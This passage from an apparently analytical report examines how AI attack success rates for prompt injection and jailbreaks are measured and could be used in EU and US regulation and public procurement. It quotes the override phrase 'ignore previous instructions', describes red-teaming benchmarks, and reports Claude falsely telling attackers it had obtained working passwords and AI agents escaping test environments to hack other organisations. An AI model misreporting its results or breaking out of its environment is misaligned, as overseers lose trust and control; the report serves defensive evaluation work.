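This rate covers one campaign that Anthropic caught, and groups that avoided detection may have done better. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them over ten days, which may have ended some attacks before they could succeed. It could also see only what the attackers did with Claude. The number of tries per target is unknown. The rate also does not measure uplift, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the same group would have broken into without AI.

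The case also shows why successes in field data need an independent check. Claude sometimes told the attackers that it had obtained working passwords when it hadn't, so a count based on its own reports would have been too high.

Researchers can at least count publicly visible attempts at prompt injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". They then checked the matches, because many came from articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The search would have missed injections in unfamiliar wording, so the true number is probably higher.

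The study's headline total of about 15,400 is larger because it includes results from two search services that the researchers queried specifically for injections. Those extra cases are useful as examples but can't be counted in a prevalence rate.

Most of these injections were not attacks in the usual sense. Site operators had placed 81% of those found in Common Crawl on their own sites, and the most widespread template in the whole collection told AI systems to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials in which they asked one of 13 models to summarise a page. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time, the highest rate in the tests. The rate was 0.2% to 1.1% when the input included the page's structure. The open competition's rates of 0.5% to 8.5% look similar, but its participants had to trigger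 harmful actions and worked hard to do so.

At the 8% rate, a model reading random pages would obey an injection about once in 1.5 million pages. An office whose assistant reads email would badly underestimate its risk if it relied on that figure, because an attacker can email the assistant directly instead of waiting for it to find a page.

Google searched the same archive and found that most injections were pranks, attempts to influence search results or instructions meant to keep AI away. Few aimed to steal data, and those were unsophisticated. The number Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute count, so the increase could be from 25 to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300.

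Data from agents in real use are closer to what an attacker's target reads. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) collected 30,552 distinct injections that browser agents had met in real use. Of the dataset's 32,187 attacked pages from real use, 651 (2%) came from email and 36% came from news sites and blogs. Comparing the risk of these sources also requires the number of pages of each kind that the agents read, including the harmless ones. If agents opened a thousand news or blog pages for every email, an email would be far more likely to contain an attack.

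### The withdrawn 80% ransomware figure

In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025) stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors were affiliated with the MIT Sloan School of Management and two with Safe Security, a cybersecurity vendor. *Newsletter #59* (Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, 2025) repeated the figure as the share of attacks "powered by AI". In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025), an article in a trade publication, stated that the figure was based on comprehensive real-world data.

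Security researchers strongly criticized the paper in public at the end of October. Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that MIT had taken it offline by 31 October. MIT said a revised version was in preparation, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

The paper attributed 2,272 of the 2,811 ransomware events in its dataset to "AI-enabled" criminals, which is where the 80% came from. It lists eight such groups, whose attacks add up to exactly 2,272. The researchers had therefore counted every attack by a group they had labelled AI-enabled, whether or not anyone had found AI in that attack.

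| Question | What the paper shows |
|---|---|
| What did the researchers classify? | Eight groups, although the headline is about individual attacks |
| What would count as an attack without AI? | Only an attack by some other group |
| Do the cited sources support the label? | For four groups, with 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, the paper cites CISA advisories; Gooding found that these don't mention AI |
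| Does the evidence predate the attacks? | For Akira, with 314 attacks, the cited page warns that the group was "poised" to use AI in 2025 |
| Which period does the figure cover? | 2024 in one place, 2023–2024 in others |

The count of supposedly AI-driven attacks relied on those advisories for three-quarters of its cases, so the question about sources would have been enough on its own to cast doubt on it. Safe Security's commercial interest was a good reason to ask that question, but it doesn't prove that anyone distorted the data.

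The withdrawal leaves the true share unknown. Of the eight groups, only FunkSec has a cited source whose title describes the group as powered by AI, and its 74 attacks were 2.6% of the total. But other groups may have used AI without leaving traces. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that investigators keep finding the familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and devices without security updates. This is good evidence of how attackers get in, but weaker evidence of whether they used a chatbot to write a script or a ransom note.

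Even if the 80% figure had been correct, it would have measured the share of recorded attacks that involved AI, whereas an attack success rate is the share of AI-assisted attempts that succeed. If criminals used AI in 80% of all attempts and in 80% of the successful ones, attacks with and without it would succeed equally often.

### A security forecast that its makers check

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) shows how forecasters can test security estimates against events. It is published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association. Each day, EPSS gives every flaw in the main public catalogue of software flaws a probability that attackers will exploit it within the next 30 days. A statistical model calculates the probability from information such as the flaw's age, the software's maker and whether attack code is public. Forecasters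 can then compare these probabilities with records of exploitation from organisations that monitor network traffic.

The probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that attackers should exploit about 100 of every 1,000 flaws with a score of 10%. But calibration isn't enough, because people also need the scores to help them decide which flaws to fix first. In a comparison that FIRST made for October 2023, monitors detected exploitation of about 3,900 out of 139,000 flaws, or 2.8%. A forecaster who gave every flaw a score of 2.8% would have been right on average, but the scores wouldn't have shown which flaws were more likely to be exploited.

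FIRST therefore also measures how well EPSS scores identify the flaws that attackers later exploit. It compared EPSS with the common practice of fixing every flaw rated at least 7 out of 10 for severity.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws it catches | Share of selected flaws that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of at least 7 | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of at least 10% | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

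The severity rule caught more of the exploited flaws, but it required 21 times as much work. An organisation can choose between the two rules, or pick another EPSS threshold, because there is a record of how each rule performed.

That record has gaps, because EPSS counts a flaw as unexploited if the monitors can't recognise attacks on it. The monitors also mostly record attempts without showing whether the attackers got in, so EPSS can't supply an attack success rate. AI evaluators can copy its method by defining the event and the period, publishing the forecast first, and getting the outcomes from somebody other than the forecaster. Similarly, *BrowseSafe++* dates its injections so that researchers can test a detector on attacks that appeared after a chosen cut-off.

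### What AI incident reports would need to record

An AI developer could forecast, for example, that between 0.1% and 0.5% of the prompt injections its email assistant encounters in the next 90 days will succeed. Checking this forecast and comparing the result with earlier tests would require incident reports that include the following information.

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| All known attempts, including failures, and the unit of counting | Provides the denominator |
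| What the AI did, and the evidence for it | Prevents a label for a group from standing in for facts about an attack |
| Model version, tools and safeguards | Matches the incident to the system that somebody tested |
| The furthest stage the attack reached, and what stopped it | Checks each step of a model, and separates the AI's failures from the defenders' successes |
| Dates of the attempt and its discovery | Shows whether the forecast came first |
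| Number of systems covered, including those with nothing to report | Shows whether more incidents mean more attacks or just more reporting |

A reporting duty that applies only to serious harm would leave out nearly all failed attempts, so operators would have to supply those from their own logs. These logs also miss some attacks. Suppose a filter flags 5,000 injections among a million emails, and staff read a random 10,000 of the unflagged emails and find five more. That suggests the filter missed about 500 injections, with a plausible range of roughly 160 to 1,200. The missed injections are especially important because the assistant processed them without the filter's protection. If it obeyed 50 of the 500 and none of the flagged ones, the success rate would be about 0.9%, but the rate calculated from the filter's log alone would be zero.

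Checks like this suit frequent attacks. An email provider may see enough injections in a month to correct a poor forecast, but researchers modeling state espionage against power companies may wait years for a handful of outcomes. Investigators can still check individual stages of these rarer attacks, such as how often intruders who got in went on to obtain administrator rights, as long as the reports include attacks that stopped partway.

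## Using the figures in regulation

Regulators have to write rules before most of these incident records exist. So far, none of the main European or American rules on AI security sets a maximum attack success rate. They mostly require developers to test their systems, document the results and reach an "appropriate" or "adequate" level of protection.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include AI used in hiring, lending and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses to change what they do. Such an outsider might hide instructions in an email to a high-risk assistant. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but Article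 15 does not require them to declare an attack success rate. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks for measuring robustness.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review warns organisations not to mistake it for a broad pause in regulation.

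Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole EU market. As reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, it requires developers to evaluate these models under standardised protocols and to conduct and document adversarial testing. It also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model itself and the computers it runs on, but a model that is well protected against theft can still be easy to jailbreak.

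*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both articles. The main difficulty for testers is that neither article explains how to judge whether a measured attack success rate is low enough.

The closest thing to a limit on attack success is a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Even if a system isn't intended for this, its provider breaks the ban when such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible", the output requires no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it reliably. The word "reproducible" suggests that a single unusual result isn't enough, and the condition about modification sets a rough minimum for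 the attacker's effort. The European Parliament and Council don't specify how many successes in how many tries make an output reproducible, so regulators and courts will have to decide.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Commission can request documents, test a model, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A Commission implementing regulation covers the practical arrangements for testing models and selecting independent experts.

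The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the most extreme cases, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can also make a provider's promises legally binding. If a provider offered to keep a particular attack success rate below a stated level, the Commission might be able to make that limit binding for that model without a new law. The Commission calls technical talks with providers its first tool of choice, so a bad test result would probably lead to a discussion before a fine.

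The first formal cases may not depend on attack success rates. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Such a case would depend on how carefully the companies assessed the risk. A low attack success rate would be a poor defence, since nobody had attacked the agents.

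### The Code of Practice, California and NIST

Developers can use the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with Article 55, although following it isn't conclusive proof. The Code requires signatories to model each systemic risk and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros, or a word such as "moderate". Each developer sets its own measurable risk tiers, defined mainly by what the model can do. It must then justify its decision that the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case attackers get round the safeguards.

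The Code is more specific about testing. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They must also have enough time, which the Code puts at 20 business days for most tests. Independent evaluators usually have to take part. The developer must report how it ran and scored each test and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The Commission's AI Office can ask for more samples. Five are enough to show what a test looked like but too few to confirm that the judge was reliable. If one verdict in ten were wrong, all five samples would still have correct verdicts 59% of the time.

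The closest thing to a pass mark in the Code is one of its conditions for exempting a model from independent testing. The model must score no higher than an accepted "safe reference model" on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. These scores measure what the models can do, so they don't show whether the new one is harder to jailbreak.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This threshold determines which risks the act covers, but doesn't limit the probability of an incident or the success rate of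 attacks. The act also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that publishes a misleading rate could be liable.

NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluation is voluntary. It advises testers on how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results, and leaves whoever uses the results to decide what score is acceptable.

### Five ways to put a figure into a rule

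Regulators who want to go further have at least five options.

| Design | Figure it needs | How a developer could game it | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report under a fixed protocol | A measured rate | Train on the test, or run it many times and report the best result | Low: rerun part of the test |
| Duty to test by a stated process | Whatever the process produces | Hire weak attackers or stop early | Low for the paperwork, high for judging whether the testing was any good |
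| Ceiling on the measured rate | A measured rate with a confidence limit | Choose easy goals, few tries or a lenient judge; make the system refuse ordinary work | Moderate for static attacks, high for adaptive ones |
| Minimum effort to break the system | Hours, money or computation needed for a first success | Pick attackers who don't know this kind of defence, or fix only the weakness they found | High: several expert teams |
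| Limit on expected harm | A modelled rate, plus the number of attempts and the damage per success | Leave out scenarios, choose optimistic experts or assume that safeguards fail independently | Low for the arithmetic; nobody can fully check the inputs |

A duty to report attack success rates is the easiest rule to introduce because the regulator doesn't have to decide what rate is acceptable. It is also easy to game, because a developer can repeat the test and report only the lowest result. If attacks on a system succeed 5% of the time and the protocol requires 200 attempts, a developer that does this with ten runs will report about 2.8% on average. The regulator can prevent this by making developers register each run in advance and report all of them.

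Article 55 and the Code mostly impose process duties. These adapt well to new attacks, because a developer that has to use state-of-the-art methods can't keep testing with the attacks of two years ago. But a developer could test thoroughly, find that attacks succeed 40% of the time and still have met its duty to test. Whether it may then release the model depends on its own criteria for acceptable risk and on whether the regulator accepts them.

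A minimum-effort rule fits the way security specialists think. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, assumes that some vulnerabilities will always exist, so defenders should try to make attacks too difficult, expensive or risky for most people. A rule might require that experts need at least 40 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. But a team that works for 40 hours and finds nothing has only weak evidence that the system complies. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the true average could be as low as about 13 hours. Ruling out an average below 40 hours would take about 120 hours of expert work without a success. A system can also lose this protection quickly, because once somebody publishes a jailbreak that took 40 hours to find, others can copy it in minutes.

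A limit on expected harm would address what the public cares about, but current models are too uncertain for regulators to enforce one. If a rule capped yearly damage at $500 million, the most likely value in the ransomware model from Murray and colleagues, $103 million, would fall under the cap, but the upper estimate of $1.7 billion would exceed it. The model also estimates the damage from all the criminals in the scenario, whichever company's AI they use, so a regulator would still have to divide the damage among several developers with similar products.

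Developers could also get a low modelled figure by assuming that their safeguards fail independently. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of five layers of defence that each block 90% of attacks. If the layers are independent, only 0.001% of attacks get through. But if an attack that gets past the first layer has a 50% chance of getting past each of the other four, because the same disguise works on all of them, 0.625% get through, which is 625 times as many. The group states its assumption, and a regulator should insist that developers do the same and test the layers together.

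### Whether rules should contain numerical limits

The best argument for a numerical limit is that developers would know before launch what they have to achieve. Under the Code, safeguards have to be "sufficiently robust", and a developer facing a fine can argue that its safeguards were as good as anyone's. With a limit of 1% and a defined test, the dispute would be about whether the laboratory followed the procedure. Officials could also compare products, because every product would undergo the same test.

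One objection is that tests become outdated. CAISI's new attacks raised the success rate against one model from 11% to 81%. Tested only with the older attacks, that model would have met a 15% limit. A regulator can update the attacks every year, but then a product that hasn't changed may fail a limit it used to meet. Real attackers also improve, so this is acceptable in a security rule if developers know the date of each update well in advance.

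Developers may also train their models to pass the test. Keeping the attack goals secret helps, but the developer could see them once a tester sends them to a model on its servers. The Code (Samwald et al.) partly addresses this by forbidding signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of independent evaluations without the evaluators' permission. A regulator could also compare results on published practice goals with results on secret ones. A much lower success rate on the published goals would suggest that the developer had trained on them.

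The objection that nobody has shown a link between attack success rates and harm is harder to answer. Rescorla points out that sophisticated users can turn to open models, which they can run without restrictions. A strict limit on attack success rates for models that run on a company's servers might therefore move misuse to open models without reducing it. He also says current best practice for agents is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. An office might prevent more harm by stopping its assistant from sending files to outside addresses than by buying one whose attack success rate is 1% instead of 2%.

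The strength of this objection depends on what counts as a successful attack. If success means that an applicant's file leaves a licensing office, it is itself a harm, and limiting how often it happens makes sense. If success means that a chatbot answered a question about weapons, many steps separate the answer from any injury, and no field data connects the two. Numerical limits are therefore reasonable for specific actions by agents, but there is no good basis yet for a general limit on jailbreaks.

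### Testing one assistant against "ASR below 1%"

Even where a limit makes sense, a regulator also needs to define how the rate is measured. Suppose a rule requires email assistants to have an "ASR below 1%". A tester chooses 500 goals and sends ten emails per goal using published attacks, then ten more per goal using attacks that a team has adapted to the product. The published attacks succeed in 20 of 5,000 emails (0.4%) and achieve 15 of the 500 goals (3%). The adapted attacks succeed in 150 of 5,000 emails (3%) and achieve 60 goals (12%).

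The table shows the results with correct verdicts and with two imperfect judges. The strict judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 1% of failures. The lenient judge catches 30% of successes and wrongly flags none of the failures. The calculation assumes one or two successes on each goal that the published attacks achieved, and two or three on each goal that the adapted attacks achieved.

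| Attack and attempt budget | Correct verdicts | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published attacks, one email per goal | 0.4% (pass) | 1.4% (fail) | 0.1% (pass) |
| Published attacks, ten emails per goal | 3.0% (fail) | 12% (fail) | 1.1% (fail) |
| Adapted attacks, one email per goal | 3.0% (fail) | 3.7% (fail) | 0.9% (pass) |
| Adapted attacks, ten emails per goal | 12% (fail) | 20% (fail) | 7.0% (fail) |

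The same assistant passes in three cases and fails in nine. The wording of the rule would allow its developer to advertise an attack success rate of 0.1% and a critic to publish one of 20%.

The rule also leaves open whether the measured rate or the true rate has to be below 1%. If a smaller test sent one email for each of 500 goals and two succeeded, the measured rate would be 0.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%.

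A regulator could rewrite the rule as follows, using the same kinds of detail as the specification sheet:

1. An approved laboratory tests the assistant as customers receive it, with all safeguards on. Emails that the safeguards block count as failed attempts.
2. The regulator keeps a secret pool of at least 5,000 attack goals. Achieving a goal means making the assistant disclose, change or delete a particular file without the user's permission. The laboratory draws 628 goals at random.
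3. Three security specialists chosen by the regulator get a copy of the product and 200 separate practice goals for 20 working days. After that they may not revise their attacks.
4. The laboratory sends ten attack emails for each of the 628 goals, each from a new address, and restores the assistant and its files after every email.
5. The attackers achieve a goal if at least one of the ten emails causes the disclosure, change or deletion. Two trained reviewers separately examine the record of everything the assistant did, and a third settles disagreements.
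6. The assistant passes if the attackers achieve no more than two of the 628 goals and it completes at least 90% of 200 ordinary office tasks without an attack.
7. The result lapses after twelve months, or earlier if the provider changes the model, tools or safeguards.

To decide whether an assistant's attack success rate is "below 1%", the laboratory checks that attacks achieve no more than two of the 628 goals. An assistant whose true rate is exactly 1% has only a 5% chance of passing. The requirement to complete ordinary tasks stops a provider from passing with an assistant that refuses nearly everything. The assistant in the example would fail, because the adapted attacks would achieve about 75 of the 628 goals.

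A test this strict can fail assistants that comply with the 1% limit. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would fail about 60% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.1% would pass 97% of the time. To give the 0.5% assistant a 90% chance of passing while remaining equally strict at 1%, the laboratory would need roughly 2,600 goals. Even the smaller test produces 6,280 records, and if each takes three minutes to read, the two reviewers will spend about 630 hours on them in total.

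The rewritten rule has one meaning, but two laboratories could still get different results because their specialists differ in skill. The 5% figure accounts for the random choice of goals but not for the choice of specialists. The regulator could reduce this problem by having the same specialists test all the products in a given year.

### Using modelled figures to set priorities

The rewritten rule doesn't include a reason for setting the limit at 1%. If attackers pursue 300 goals a year at an office, a 1% rate means about three successes. Whether three is tolerable depends on the damage, which the regulator needs a model to estimate. The model also relies on an estimate of how many goals attackers pursue, so it is better for comparing possible limits than for justifying an exact one.

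Modelled figures can rank risks even when nobody trusts their absolute size. Suppose the middle estimate of damage from one kind of attack is ten times that from another, and each estimate is as uncertain as the ransomware estimate, whose upper end was about 200 times its lower end. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% chance that the attack with the higher estimate does more damage. That is enough to decide which to investigate first, although the regulator still couldn't say whether either causes more than $100 million of damage a year.

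When a regulator compares two estimates, an error that affects both equally, such as too high a count of criminal groups, cancels out, which makes the ranking more reliable than the estimates themselves. But an error in only one estimate can reverse the ranking, so regulators should rank only estimates produced in the same way.

The regulator can also use a model to decide which AI abilities to test first. In the ransomware baseline, attackers had a 50% chance of getting malicious code to run and a 90% chance of collecting the data they wanted. If AI made the first step certain and changed nothing else, the attack would succeed twice as often, compared with only 11% more often if AI made just the second step certain. These proportions stay the same whether there are 10 criminal groups or 40, so the regulator can act on them without settling that dispute. It should test whether AI helps attackers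 run malicious code before testing whether it helps them collect data.

The most practical use of a modelled figure in a rule is to trigger further testing. A regulator could require an adaptive test whenever the upper end of a modelled range exceeds a stated amount of damage. If the model is wrong, the developer pays for an unnecessary test. If the rule instead set a legal limit on the modelled figure, the same mistake could keep a safe product off the market or leave a dangerous one on it.

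## Using the figures in procurement

A public buyer only has to decide what attack success rate is tolerable for one product in one use, not for a whole market, and it can set contract terms that no regulator could impose on everyone. For example, the imaginary licensing office from the specification sheet wants an email assistant for its case workers. Before it publishes a tender, the office should decide what the assistant may read and what it may do without approval, because this determines which rates are relevant. An assistant that only drafts replies carries much less risk than one that sends them.

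### What purchasing rules ask for

US civilian agencies buy AI under memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It tells them to write contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring a system after buying it, and to ask vendors for notice before they add AI features. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI and include it in contractors' obligations.

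The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, expects developers to test a system's security before release and operators to test it before deployment, preferably with independent testers. It also advises developers to treat a major update as a new version that needs new security tests. The European standards body ETSI based its technical specification TS 104 223 on the code.

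These documents give a buyer good reason to demand tests and retests. None of them sets a maximum attack success rate or an attempt budget, so the buyer has to set both in its tender.

### Reading a developer's published rates

The office can ask each bidder for rates at one, ten and 100 attempts, with safeguards on and off, for every route by which outside text reaches the assistant. Rates can differ by route. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few attacks worked when they came directly through the chat, but more did when they came through tools and outside content. The office should also check that the rates cover the kind of attack it is worried about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection, and an office worried about strangers' emails needs the section on prompt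 injection.

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers several kinds of agent. In the table, a scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without safeguards specific to prompt injection | With them |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark, 37 scenarios | 0.1% with one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not reported |
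| Coding, older attacker, 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios broken | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios broken |
| Coding, stronger attacker, same scenarios and budget | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios broken | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios broken |
| Operating a computer, 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios broken | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios broken |
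| Web browsing, 10 attempts at each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios broken | 0% of attempts, none broken |

A bidder could truthfully quote 0.1% or 56.87% for the same model. The setting where models are more vulnerable has also changed since February. In the figures VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in the coding environment, and the model was most vulnerable when it operated a computer. Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable when coding than when operating a computer. The models and the attackers both changed, so this isn't a trend, but a buyer who concluded in February that coding agents were safe would have been badly wrong by September.

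The two coding rows differ only in the attacker. Both attackers are versions of Shade, an automated red-teaming tool from Gray Swan, which ran the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Without the extra safeguards, Claude Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, which succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5, but much worse than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one, which succeeded in 90.93%.

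Anthropic reasonably calls the stronger test highly permissive, because the attacker practised on the same 40 scenarios that it then attacked. CAISI, by contrast, had measured its new attacks on held-out tasks. A stranger who writes to the licensing office has had no such practice. The older attacker was at a disadvantage because it had adapted to the scenarios but not to Fable 5.1. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones.

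The safeguards in the coding tests are probes, detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Against the stronger attacker, they cut successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without them. The office would gain a lot from probes if its mail system blocked a sender after a few suspicious messages, but very little if an attacker could send 200.

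### Which model gave the answer

Buyers of Fable 5.1 sometimes get answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a filter redirects requests that it flags as possible hacking. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses, so the 9.26% figure mostly measures Opus 4.8. In the second, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests and, by calculation, attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten of those. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

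That contrast probably makes Fable 5.1 look better than it is, because the filter doesn't divide requests at random and may send the most effective attacks to the older model. Still, the office is buying the combined system. The browser test gave a similar result. Attacks succeeded in roughly one in six of the attempts that ended up with Opus 4.8 and in fewer than one in 100 of those that stayed with Fable 5.1. But on the general benchmark, the fallback made no visible difference. A bidder should therefore report how often another model answers, and which one.

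Default settings also matter, because the published rates may not cover them. The safeguards in the browser test were "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second detector that can block the agent's actions. Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, but the coding tests used only the probes, so neither coding row gives the expected rate for Claude Code with its default settings. That rate may well be lower than 12.80%, but a buyer would have to ask for a test to find out.

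### Figures that change although the model doesn't

In July, The Decoder reported that attackers hijacked Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's general benchmark, and Claude Fable 5 in 2.8%. By September, Anthropic was reporting 4.8% and 6.5% for the same models, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks and starting to include responses from fallback models. A bidder who compared July's figure for one product with September's for another would introduce a difference caused by these changes in measurement.

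The September comparison with other developers also needs care. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest rival, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protection against injection, but it tested the rivals through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. Any such safeguards would have lowered the rivals' rates, so they can't explain Claude's lead.

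But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Anthropic left out models that contestants had targeted in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. That is fair to those models, but it means that none of the attacks were tailored to the remaining ones. More generally, a low score does little to distinguish products when most good ones score close to zero, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests by July 2026.

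Published figures can also be wrong. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier tests of Claude 5 models had used step-by-step reasoning, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic disclosed the error and published corrected results. A buyer who had compared products using the old figures would have needed the new ones, so a contract should require the supplier to pass on corrections.

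### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models

Government tests avoid some of these problems. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with leading American ones. CAISI ran the models as agents on simulated tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on American frontier models. CAISI reported that agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious programs and gave away users' login details as a result. In a separate test with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

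A buyer can't tell from the ratio of 12 how often the attacks worked. Rates of 60% and 5% give the same ratio as rates of 6% and 0.5%. An office might reasonably accept the model with the 6% rate if it were much cheaper and had few permissions.

A stronger objection concerns the choice of comparison. The evaluators ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights on their own servers, while most of the leading American models are available only through their developers' services, which may add protection. An agency that must keep its data on its own machines can't use those services, so it needs a comparison with other downloadable models, protected by the filters it would install. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology abroad. That is a reason to look for the test conditions and the underlying records, though a slightly favourable set-up is unlikely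 to explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%.

The evaluation gave agencies choosing a model in late 2025 good evidence against connecting an unprotected DeepSeek model to staff email. It is weak evidence about DeepSeek's current models, or about products that add their own safeguards to a DeepSeek model.

### A tender with two products

Suppose the licensing office receives two bids. The supplier of product A reports an attack success rate of 1%, measured with static attacks and one attempt per goal. The supplier of product B reports 5%, measured with adaptive attacks and up to 100 attempts per goal. The lower rate doesn't show that A is safer, because B was put through a harder test.

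Even if both products faced the same kind of attack, their figures would not be directly comparable, because A's 1% is the success rate for one attempt and B's 5% is the rate for 100. If every goal has the same 1% chance on product A, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at each achieves 63% of goals. If instead 1% of goals succeed every time and the rest never do, the rate stays at 1%. A's rate at 100 attempts could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 63%, a range that includes B's 5%. Likewise, B's rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 5%, a range that includes A's 1%.

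The uncertainty is greater still because nobody has tried to adapt an attack to product A. The examples of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.1 show how far a rate can rise when somebody uses a stronger attack. Based on the two bids, either product could be much safer than the other.

The office would learn more by giving both products the same test. It could expand the 100 goals on its specification sheet to 300 and keep them secret. It would then hire two teams of specialists and give each the same number of days with both products. One team would start with A and the other with B, so that neither product always faces the more practised attackers. The teams would send ten emails per goal to each product, with all safeguards on. The office would also give both products the same ordinary work.

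The tender has to define a successful attack before the test. SecurityWeek reports that in June 2026 a researcher presented outputs as evidence of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Even if both replies are correct, they might not satisfy a customer. It makes no difference to the office which model disclosed an applicant's file, so the office should count any disclosure by the product as a successful attack and name the person who decides doubtful cases.

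Say the attackers achieve 36 of the 300 goals on product A (12%) and 24 on product B (8%). They achieve 12 of these goals on both products, 24 only on A and 12 only on B. If the products were equally secure, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 15. The test gives the office a moderately good reason to prefer B on security, but it doesn't justify paying a great deal more for it.

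A small office may not be able to afford such a test, but several agencies that want the same kind of assistant can share the cost. They would need to agree on the goals and the attempt budget. Each agency would then need to rerun a smaller set of attacks with its own permissions in place.

### Permissions and human approval

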